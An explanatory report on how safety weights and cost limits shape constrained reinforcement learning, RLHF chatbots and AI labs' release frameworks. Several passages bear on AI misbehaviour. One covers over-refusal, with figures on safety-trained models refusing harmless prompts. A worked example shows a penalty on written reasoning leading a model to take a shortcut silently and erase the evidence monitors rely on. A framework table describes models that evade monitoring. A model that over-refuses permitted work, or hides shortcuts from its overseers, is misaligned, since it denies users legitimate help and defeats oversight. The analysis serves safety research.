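In simulations of robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. A much larger K_I also suppressed the oscillation, but it made the weight jump between extremes and lowered the return. The derivative term prevented cost from overshooting its limit on a hard task with a four-legged robot.

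Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later criticised PID control in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that it adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the basic rule. They added a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting.

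Researchers also disagree about how fast the multiplier should change. According to Stooke and colleagues, convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should change faster than the policy. In a simulation with a single choice between two actions, a slow multiplier left the policy swinging between extremes, while a fast one let it settle on the right mixture. This is a hard case for a slow multiplier because the solution is a mixture. Which of the two changes faster may matter less where one policy is clearly best.

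### Abrupt switching

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the multiplier's target. For a fixed policy, the mathematically best multiplier is zero if cost is even slightly below the limit, and the largest value allowed if cost is slightly above it. Control engineers call this response "bang-bang". The basic rule softens it by changing the multiplier in small steps, but the target still jumps between these two extremes.

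Their replacement computes the multiplier afresh from each batch of runs and varies it smoothly. It uses the average cost and a second average that gives more weight to runs with high returns, since training is likely to push the policy towards those. The penalty starts when the sum of the two averages exceeds the limit. If every run has the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost exceeds half the limit.

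The method was tested on simulated walking robots with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per task. On Ant, the share of training updates with cost above the limit fell from 38.7% with an ordinary adaptive multiplier to 6.7% with this method. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The two methods had almost identical final returns on Ant.

Some of this improvement comes from starting early. On Ant, a variant that always aimed at half the limit exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, against 52.9% for a similar variant that aimed at the full limit. The multiplier also changed more than ten times as much per update, on average, as under the ordinary rule. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the new method still exceeded the limit in 27.1% of updates. Yu and colleagues prove convergence only for systems small enough to list every situation in a table, so the proof does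 not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

### Average cost and rare disasters

All of these methods control an average, and very different systems can have the same one. Consider three systems:

| System | Average cost | Runs with cost above 10 | Average cost of the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 in every run | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Costs 100 in one run in 100, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
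| Costs 1,000 in one run in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 100 |

Any given safety weight deducts the same amount from all three, and either all of them meet a limit on average cost or none do.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this problem in *Sauté RL*. They built a simulated double pendulum in which doing the task well tends to incur safety cost, and limited that cost to 40. Training with an ordinary adaptive multiplier met the limit on average, but the resulting policy was cautious from some starting positions and pursued reward from others. In some runs, the pendulum behaved much as if there were no limit.

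A chance constraint caps the share of bad runs. For example, it might allow at most 0.5% of runs to cause more than 10 units of harm. It doesn't limit how bad those runs can be, so the second system in the table would fail this 0.5% limit and the third would pass, even though the third system's disasters are ten times worse. Peng and colleagues used a chance constraint when they required their simulated car to have a minimum probability of staying safe.

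A tail constraint limits the average harm in the worst runs, say the worst 1%. This average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. To train with this constraint, researchers choose a cut-off, ignore harm below it and multiply any excess by 100, because the worst 1% is a hundredth of all runs. An adaptive multiplier can then enforce the limit on this new measure as before. But each adjustment relies on less data, because a batch of 100 runs contains only one from the worst 1%.

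Sootla and colleagues went further and tried to keep every run within the limit. Their system takes the remaining safety budget as an input and receives a large fixed penalty at every step once that budget is used up. On the pendulum tasks, all the test runs stayed within budget. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded it, while runs trained with an ordinary multiplier did so regularly. The tail constraint they tried for comparison failed on a robot arm and elsewhere could still leave a significant number of runs over budget. Their proof that every run stays within the limit requires an infinite penalty, which training can only approximate with a large finite one. Raising the penalty to 10,000 or more produced additional outliers, which they attribute to numerical problems in training.

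Zhang and colleagues (2026) also want safety throughout, and they impose a limit on every situation the system may enter. They argue that a single multiplier penalises all situations alike, which makes a system too cautious in safe situations and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They therefore train a second neural network to produce a separate multiplier for each situation. Their mathematical model assumes that each action has one certain result. When chance affects the results, a policy that is never unsafe may not exist.

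### Limits that hold with high confidence

An estimate of average cost can also be wrong because it comes from a limited sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this problem for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They use one learned model to score helpfulness, which supplies the reward, and another to score harm, which supplies the cost. They set aside part of their data before training begins.

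During training, the procedure is deliberately pessimistic and applies the limit to the estimated average cost plus a margin for sampling error. It then tests the finished model on data that was set aside and calculates an upper bound on the model's true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to an earlier model.

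Suppose the limit is zero (learned cost scores can be negative) and the developer wants 95% confidence that a model's true average is within it. A model averages −0.05 over 1,000 test responses, with a standard deviation of 1. The upper bound is about −0.05 + 0.052 = 0.002, so the model fails even though its measured average is within the limit. It would pass with the same average and standard deviation over 2,000 responses.

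Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of their method returning a model that breaks the limit is no greater than a level the user chooses. They applied the method to three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee covers the average harm score, so a model that gives one catastrophic answer in a million could pass. It also assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test and that the model that scores harm is accurate.

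### Putting safety strictly first

A designer who doesn't want to trade safety for return at any rate can rank safety first. Under this strict priority ordering, called a lexicographic ordering, the designer always prefers the policy with the lower safety cost and compares returns only when safety costs are equal. In the four-policy example, this rule selects C, and it would still select C if another policy had a return of 1,000 and a safety cost of 0.001.

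No finite weight reproduces this ordering in general, because a large enough return could outweigh an increase in cost at any weight. Strict priority breaks the continuity condition because no amount of return makes up for even a small increase in cost. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend utility theory from single numbers to several dimensions.

The drawback of putting safety strictly first is that the lower-priority goal hardly ever affects the choice. It only decides between policies that tie on safety, and two policies almost never tie, because researchers estimate average costs from noisy samples, to many decimal places. A delivery robot that followed this rule would probably stay in the depot, because any journey carries some risk of passing too close to a pedestrian.

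The usual remedy is to allow some slack, choosing the policy with the highest return among all those whose cost is within a set margin of the lowest possible. With a slack of 1 in the four-policy example, the best choice is again the coin toss between B and C, and the shadow price is again 2.5. This brings back an exchange rate between return and cost, which the designer now sets by choosing the slack.

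Slack and a fixed limit differ when the task gets harder. If the safest available policy had a harm score of 3, a slack of 1 above that score would permit a score of 4. No policy could meet a fixed limit of 1, so an adaptive multiplier would keep rising until it hit the ceiling the engineers had set.

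## How does a safety weight behave in training language models?

Harm in a chatbot's answers is a matter of judgement and cannot be counted like a simulated robot's collisions, so developers usually train a second model to estimate it. The safety weight multiplies this estimate, so the weight's effect depends on how the developers built the estimate and how the training software rescales it.

### Two scores learned from human comparisons

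Developers commonly refine chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If annotators make only one overall choice per pair, each has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, when someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer.

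*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, which should give unsafe answers a positive score and safe answers a negative one.

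Both models convert a difference between scores into a probability:

probability that people rank A above B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 1 between two responses' scores means that annotators would favor the higher-scoring one in 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means 88%. At a safety weight (λ) of 1, training will give up an advantage in helpfulness that annotators would see in 73% of comparisons to avoid a difference in harm that they would also see in 73%. If a developer hires new annotators who agree with each other less, the scores move closer together, and the amount of helpfulness that training gives up to avoid the same harm can change even though λ stays the same.

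Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead and used an adaptive multiplier to enforce the limit. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Chittepu and colleagues' high-confidence method builds on this approach.

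Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot with seven billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. Before each new round, researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that had succeeded to the training data. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original. The adaptive multiplier also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed ratio did.

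### What heavier weights have done

In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested eight penalties between 5 and 50 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They used about 27,000 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset that marks the more helpful answer in each pair and labels each answer safe or unsafe. Learned models then scored the results for helpfulness and harm.

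With a light penalty, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. A penalty of 30 gave the best combination of helpfulness and safety. At 40 and above, the model avoided risky answers more often and became less helpful, without becoming more harmless.

If training finds the best policy, a heavier weight should never reduce return without reducing cost. Nguyen and colleagues point to a numerical problem in their training objective, which contains a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with the penalty. At a penalty of 40, that factor can be as large as e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, which is large enough to distort the training steps. The best value of 30 is therefore specific to one small model, one dataset and one training method, and would be a poor guide for other setups.

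Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, used a fixed weight with a one-sided penalty:

training objective = return − λ × (average cost above the limit, or zero if there is none)

In the four-policy example with a cost limit of 1, the one-sided penalty can make the coin toss between B and C the only best policy, whereas an ordinary weight could at best make it tie with other policies. With the one-sided penalty, the coin toss always scores 5.5 because it stays within the limit, while B scores 8 − λ and C scores 3. The coin toss therefore beats every other policy at any weight λ above 2.5.

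Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the safety weight λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the designer will tolerate an excess of 0.1, the proof requires a λ of at least 100. The proof assumes that a policy within the limit can earn an average reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −10, the proof requires a λ of at least 200. Pandit and colleagues used a λ of 20 in their main experiments.

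They also compared a fixed weight of 30 with an adaptive one that ranged from 3 to 10. With the adaptive weight, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, moved below the safety threshold. With the fixed weight, all responses were below the threshold, but many had low helpfulness scores, including some that were safe and potentially useful. The two weights differed in both their size and how they were set, so the comparison cannot show whether a fixed weight of 10 would have done better than the adaptive one.

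### Why refusals are the usual price

A refusal is safe on almost any prompt, so a model that cannot tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones can easily reduce its safety penalty by refusing both.

Suppose a model cannot tell which 5 of 100 borderline questions are malicious, and must either answer them all or refuse them all. It earns one point for each harmless question it answers and incurs one unit of cost, multiplied by the safety weight λ, for each malicious one. Answering scores 95 − 5λ and refusing scores zero, so the model refuses all 100 when λ is above 19. If the cost model also wrongly flags 20 of the 95 harmless answers, answering scores 95 − 25λ, and the model refuses when λ is above 3.8.

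Errors like these may be common. Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled examples. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. One response it scored as unsafe refused to help steal government data and called the practice "dangerous and unethical". A replacement model trained only on safe and unsafe labels wrongly flagged 22 of the safe answers and missed 8 of the unsafe ones.

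They blame the harm rankings. Even when two answers are both harmless, the cost model has to score one as more harmful, which may push that answer's cost above zero. In their illustration, five answers produce ten comparisons, and a safe answer that is always on the more harmful side ends up with a cost of about +0.1. But the annotators for Safe RLHF compared two answers at a time, so each answer had one comparison and one label, and the same calculation then gives −0.45. Dai and colleagues also reported that their cost model separated safe and unsafe answers into two clusters. The rankings can cause such errors in principle, but they may not explain 422 of them.

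A better cost model can improve safety without a heavier weight. Pandit and colleagues trained four versions of their system and had people judge the responses to 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, one-sided | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Replacement | Adaptive | 71.0% | 64.5% |
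| Replacement | Fixed, one-sided | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Replacing the cost model alone helped slightly more than changing the penalty alone, and making both changes helped far more than either. All of the test prompts were attacks, so the test does not measure how often the models refuse ordinary questions.

In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that answers questions about images, refused harmless prompts. After the model was trained on SPA-VL, an existing safety dataset, its over-refusal score rose from 0.085 to 0.175 on OR-Bench and from 17% to 27% on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts. The share of unsafe responses in one set of adversarial conversations fell only from about 18% to 15%.

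Zhu and colleagues' own method reduced that share to about 11%, and over-refusal fell below its original level, to 0.075 on OR-Bench and 13% on PHTest. Yet their reward, 0.1 × helpfulness + safety, was equivalent to a safety weight of 10. They first trained the model on about 500 examples, most of them refusals that gave a reason, and then on conversations in which harmful intent emerged gradually. Over-refusal therefore depends on more than the size of the weight, and training that helps a model recognise harmful requests can reduce both kinds of error.

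### Agents that act without asking

When a model uses tools, refusing may be dangerous too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

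Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety, on helpfulness, on one and then the other, or on both at once. He then measured how much each model's safety and helpfulness scores had changed. The changes fell along a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77), including those for models trained on both goals at once.

Safety and helpfulness scores had almost no correlation across the training data (R² = 0.01), so the trade-off did not come from the examples. Some of the examples came from GPT-5.1, which averaged 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness. The four starting models averaged between 1.4 and 1.7 for safety. An agent can do well on both safety and helpfulness by using its tools to find a safe approach before acting.

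The line therefore describes only what this training achieved, and better results are possible. Plaut used one training method and one set of tasks, had much less data for training on both goals at once, and never varied a safety weight. If a safety weight did move models along a line this straight, a small change in the weight could have a large effect, as in the DroneCircle simulation.

### How normalisation changes the weight

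Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of perhaps eight answers. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

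With a reward and a cost, the software can combine them before or after this normalisation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out what happens if it combines them first. Measured in standard deviations, the effective weights are:

effective weight on reward = spread of reward / spread of combined score

effective weight on cost = λ × spread of cost / spread of combined score

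Suppose λ is 1, reward has a spread of 1, cost has a spread of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. The combined score then has a spread of √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005. The effective weights are 0.995 for reward and 0.0995 for cost, so reward counts ten times as much as cost even though the nominal weights are equal. If the software normalises each score before combining them, both count equally.

Whether combining first is a distortion, as Girgis and colleagues believe, depends on what the designer meant by a weight of 1. Within a group, combining first divides the whole combined score by a single number, so one unit of cost still cancels one unit of reward in the original units. With separate normalisation, one unit of cost cancels ten units of reward. A designer who chose the weight in real units, such as parcels and close passes, would want to combine first, while one who meant "care about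 both equally" would want to normalise separately.

A different problem arises when all the rewards in a group are equal. Only the costs then distinguish the answers. An answer's combined score differs from the group average by −λ × (its cost − average cost), and the spread of the combined scores is λ × the spread of cost. Dividing one by the other gives:

−(cost − average cost) / spread of cost

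The safety weight λ cancels out. If two of eight answers have a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of zero, those two get −1.73 and the others get +0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 100. The penalty has no effect only when λ is exactly zero.

Conversely, if all the costs are equal, reward has its full effect, however small its nominal weight. This could explain why Zhu and colleagues' model remained helpful when helpfulness had a weight of only 0.1. They combined the scores before normalising, so whenever all eight attempts at a conversation were equally safe, normalising cancelled out the 0.1.

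Normalisation can also erase differences in severity. If one answer in a group of eight has a cost and the rest have none, its normalised cost is 2.65 whether the original cost was 1 or 100. Under separate normalisation, training therefore penalises a minor lapse in one group as heavily as a severe one in another.

### Why a weight of 0.01 kept an agent out of lava

Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to cross a ten-by-ten grid in which a fifth of the tiles were lava. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and each step onto lava carried a penalty of 1. They tested nine lava weights from 0 to 1. When they combined the two scores before normalising them, even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. Taken at face value, that weight means it would take a hundred steps onto lava to cancel out the reward for reaching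 the goal once. When they normalised the scores separately before combining them, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

Cancellation predicts both results, provided that groups often tie on reward. Each group contained eight runs, and reward could only be 0 or 1. A group ties if all eight runs reach the goal or all eight fail. If each run succeeds independently with the same probability, ties are common when the agent is very bad or very good:

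| Chance of reaching the goal | Groups that tie on reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Most groups therefore push the agent away from lava at full strength early in training, when it seldom reaches the goal, and again once it reaches the goal reliably. Between those stages, a weight of 0.01 has little influence. Runs in the same group also share a starting position, which probably makes ties more common than the table suggests.

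One result fits the cancellation explanation less well. The agent had a battery, and some runs also penalised letting it run low, with a weight of 0.1. In a group that tied on reward but differed in battery cost, this penalty should have far outweighed a lava penalty with a weight of 0.01. Yet when the scores were combined first, the agent visited lava equally often with or without the battery penalty. Cancellation can explain that only if most groups also tied on battery cost, perhaps because the agent quickly learned to recharge. Girgis and colleagues do not report how often groups tied, so cancellation is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. Counting ties during training would test it.

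The problem also appears outside grid worlds. Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, using an adaptive multiplier to keep the car on the road. When they combined the scores before normalising them, the multiplier rose almost to its maximum and the weight on progress fell close to zero. The car still missed the target of staying on the road in 99% of cases, and it kept making more progress. If most groups contained only paths that stayed on the road, progress would have had its full effect in those groups, whatever its weight. With separate normalisation, 92.8% of paths in one set of test scenes stayed on the road, compared with 88.7% when the scores were combined first.

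A similar effect appeared in language models that solved school mathematics problems. Training rewarded short answers and required a minimum rate of correct ones. A model with seven billion parameters got 88.7% of the problems right when the scores were normalised separately, but 73.1% when they were combined before normalisation. Its answers were less than half as long in the second case.

### Settings that act as weights

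Several other choices shift the balance between helpfulness and safety, and a record of λ alone would miss them.

Most methods penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. In Nguyen and colleagues' formulation, the best policy divides the starting model's odds of giving an unsafe answer rather than an equally helpful safe one by e^(C/β), where C is the safety penalty and β is the weight on drift. Suppose a model starts out giving unsafe answers half the time and C is 1. The best policy then gives unsafe answers 27% of the time with β at 1, 12% with β at 0.5, and 2% with β at 0.25. Raising β to make training more stable therefore also weakens the effect of the safety penalty.

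Changing the training data can have the same effect as raising the safety weight. Nguyen and colleagues wanted the effect of a very large penalty without its numerical problems, so they edited the training pairs. If the more helpful answer was unsafe and the other was safe, they swapped the two so that training favoured the safe one. If both were unsafe, they removed the pair. They could then use a moderate penalty. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of ordinary and safety-related prompts in every round. Raising the share of safety-related prompts from 10% to 20%, for example, doubles the share of training in which the safety penalty matters, which can work much like a heavier weight.

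The order of training can matter too, though it made only a modest difference in Plaut's experiments. When a first stage of safety training was followed by a second stage of training on helpfulness, 84% of the safety gain remained. When he reversed the order, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained. Either way, the agent ended up close to one trained on safety alone, though slightly more helpful and less safe if helpfulness came last.

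Grading rules can count the same harm twice. Under ToolEmu's original instructions, an agent's helpfulness score depended partly on whether it had completed the task safely. Plaut removed that criterion so that the helpfulness and safety scores would measure different things. If he had kept it and trained on the sum of the two scores, an unsafe action could have lost points in both, as if safety had a heavier weight. Pandit and colleagues' annotators marked any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent purpose. That rule increases the penalty for answering legitimate questions from, say, a locksmith or a novelist.

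Some designers multiply scores instead of subtracting one from another, which makes the trade-off between helpfulness and safety vary from answer to answer. If both scores run from 0 to 1, raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the total score of an answer with a helpfulness of 0.8, but only 0.02 to one with a helpfulness of 0.2. A completely unhelpful refusal scores zero, however safe it is.

Multiplication can also make learning harder. The driving test used by Girgis and colleagues multiplies its main safety scores, so a single collision reduces a path's total to zero. When every path in a group scores zero, the model has nothing to learn from. In one part of the test, a model's score fell from 0.651 to 0.612 after it was trained directly on this total. Their constrained method with separate normalisation scored 0.774.

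Filters that check answers after training have a safety weight built into their cut-off. Suppose a harmless answer is worth one point and a harmful one loses λ points, where λ is the safety weight. If the filter estimates that an answer has probability p of being harmful, letting it through is worthwhile when 1 − p is greater than λp, which means p must be below 1 / (1 + λ). A cut-off of 50% corresponds to a safety weight of 1, a cut-off of 10% to a weight of 9, and a cut-off of 1% to a weight of 99. This holds only if the filter's probabilities are accurate.

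### Changing the weight after training

Developers can also apply a safety weight each time a model answers, without changing the model. Pandit and colleagues had their model write ten candidate answers to each prompt. They scored each candidate by its reward minus λ times any cost above the limit, and returned the one with the highest score. A human expert judged the chosen answers to 80 prompts from their model and from a Safe RLHF model that used the same selection method. For Pandit and colleagues' model, 76 answers were safe, and 73 of those were also helpful. For the Safe RLHF model, 49 were safe, and 44 of those were also helpful.

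With a large enough weight, this method nearly always avoids an unsafe choice if at least one candidate is safe and the cost model is accurate. Neither condition is certain, and a successful jailbreak may make all ten candidates unsafe. Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is safe, but also the chance that the cost model mistakes a harmful one for safe. Pandit and colleagues note that when the scores contain errors, generating more candidates may stop improving the result.

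*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes LARA, a method that also leaves the original model unchanged. It applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer. With either approach, an operator could use a heavier weight for a children's service than for a research laboratory without training a second model. The model's behaviour then depends on a setting that is not in its training records.

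### A penalty on the wrong output

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts could apply to this written reasoning instead of to the shortcuts.

A small example shows why a penalty like this can fail at any weight. Suppose that a shortcut earns a return of 3 and doing the task properly earns 2, and that the penalty applies only if the model writes about the shortcut:

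| Behaviour | Return | Measured cost | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 3 | 1 | 3 − λ |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Does the task properly | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With any weight above zero, the best policy is to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Measured cost falls to zero, as the theory requires, but raising the weight further never makes doing the task properly worthwhile. The penalty also removes the written evidence that people could have used to detect the shortcut.

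## How do release frameworks state the risk they accept?

A release framework needs a rule that turns test results and expert opinion into a verdict that a risk is acceptable. Suppose a company worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could adopt any of these rules:

- If the model can help a novice make a known pathogen, we will not release it without extra safeguards.
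- We will not release the model if doing so adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 50 people.
- We will not release the model unless it refuses at least 95% of the dangerous questions in our test.

The rule about novices is a capability threshold. It sets when the company should add safeguards but not when those safeguards are sufficient, so the company needs a further rule. The rule about yearly chance limits the harm itself, but someone has to estimate the chance. The rule about refusals is a pass mark. Anyone with the test can check whether a model passes, but the rule limits harm only as far as answers in the test predict what people will be able to do with the model.

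Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use capability thresholds and then judge whether their safeguards are good enough. None of them has published a maximum probability of harm. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, published two pass marks in 2025 and dropped them in June 2026.

### Safeguards in proportion to the risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is built around "critical capability levels". To set one, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. For example, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

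Version 3.1 also introduced lower, "tracked" levels. The tracked level for these weapons concerns attacks by the same people that would cause significant rather than severe harm. Neither definition includes a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

A model can improve between full assessments, so Google also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. For example, if a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test and scores tend to rise by ten points between assessments, an alert threshold of 70 would give just enough warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, usually more safeguards. If they find the model is still far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the test was too easy,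 but it means an alert doesn't commit Google to any particular action.

Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model has reached none of the capability levels, because it should then lack the abilities to contribute much to severe or significant harm. If the model has reached a capability level for misuse, Google may release it once staff judge that safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level".

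That rule is circular on its own. Any content it has comes from the factors Google considers: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other public models already allow. At a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

Google calls proportionality central to these judgements and says safeguards should match the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Proportionality works more like a safety weight than a cost limit, because a safeguard that slows Google down more has to remove more risk to be worthwhile.

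Google weighs risk against innovation most clearly in its advice on protecting models from theft, which uses a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND. For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, Google recommends a little more than level 2. It argues that higher levels would probably slow innovation too much, since defenders could adapt if someone stole the model. For a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost, it recommends level 4 even though this would slow innovation, but adds that the whole industry would have to do the same. Google doesn't quantify the risks or the lost innovation, so outsiders can't calculate from these two cases how much risk it would accept to avoid slowing innovation.

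### Tiers without a cut-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older of its two frameworks, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that has reached High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

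OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI is now revising this framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing threshold when it placed a model at Critical for the first time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal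 use, and maintains safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

OpenAI (2026) published its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers much smaller disasters than the older document, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of property damage or losses. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. It applies to "foreseeable and material" risks, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a chance of one in 10,000 per year is material.

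For three kinds of risk, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Offers help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
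| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

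OpenAI also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but lists no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI doesn't set a maximum acceptable tier. Staff consider the tier a model has reached, the strength of its safeguards, and the scale and probability of the remaining harm. A Tier 3 model with excellent safeguards could therefore pass even if a Tier 2 model with poor ones failed. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce that risk. If the risk is acceptable, staff record their reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold, which makes warning signs harder to dismiss later.

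OpenAI's framework also calls for "appropriate safety margins". When a limit is numerical, its margin can be measured, like the allowance for sampling error in Chittepu and colleagues' training method. OpenAI describes its tiers in words, which provide no such scale, so its margin is mostly a rule about who bears the burden of proof. If testers can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI may treat it as having crossed. It also treats the abilities found in one round of testing as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

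### A strong argument, and a threshold with numbers

Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic tied its capability thresholds to fixed packages of protections called AI Safety Levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once a model crosses a threshold.

If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a company relies heavily on a model that could plausibly sabotage the company's work, the developer should argue that the model will not do so in ways that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

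This approach lets developers use whatever evidence and safeguards work best at the time. Anthropic acknowledges one drawback, that an argument one developer considers strong may seem weak to another. It would like third parties to judge such arguments.

The phrase "significantly more likely" is also vague. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds one in a million, whereas doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance adds one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as much. A developer could call either increase significant, or neither, depending on whether it meant relative or absolute risk.

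These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them unconditionally on its own. Instead, it compares risks and benefits. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, but other bodies must also approve if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing. The comparison itself sets no upper limit on risk, so in principle a large enough benefit could justify any risk.

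Anthropic does use numbers in one of its thresholds, which concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if either of these is true:

1. Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

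Progress counts as doubled only if it is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

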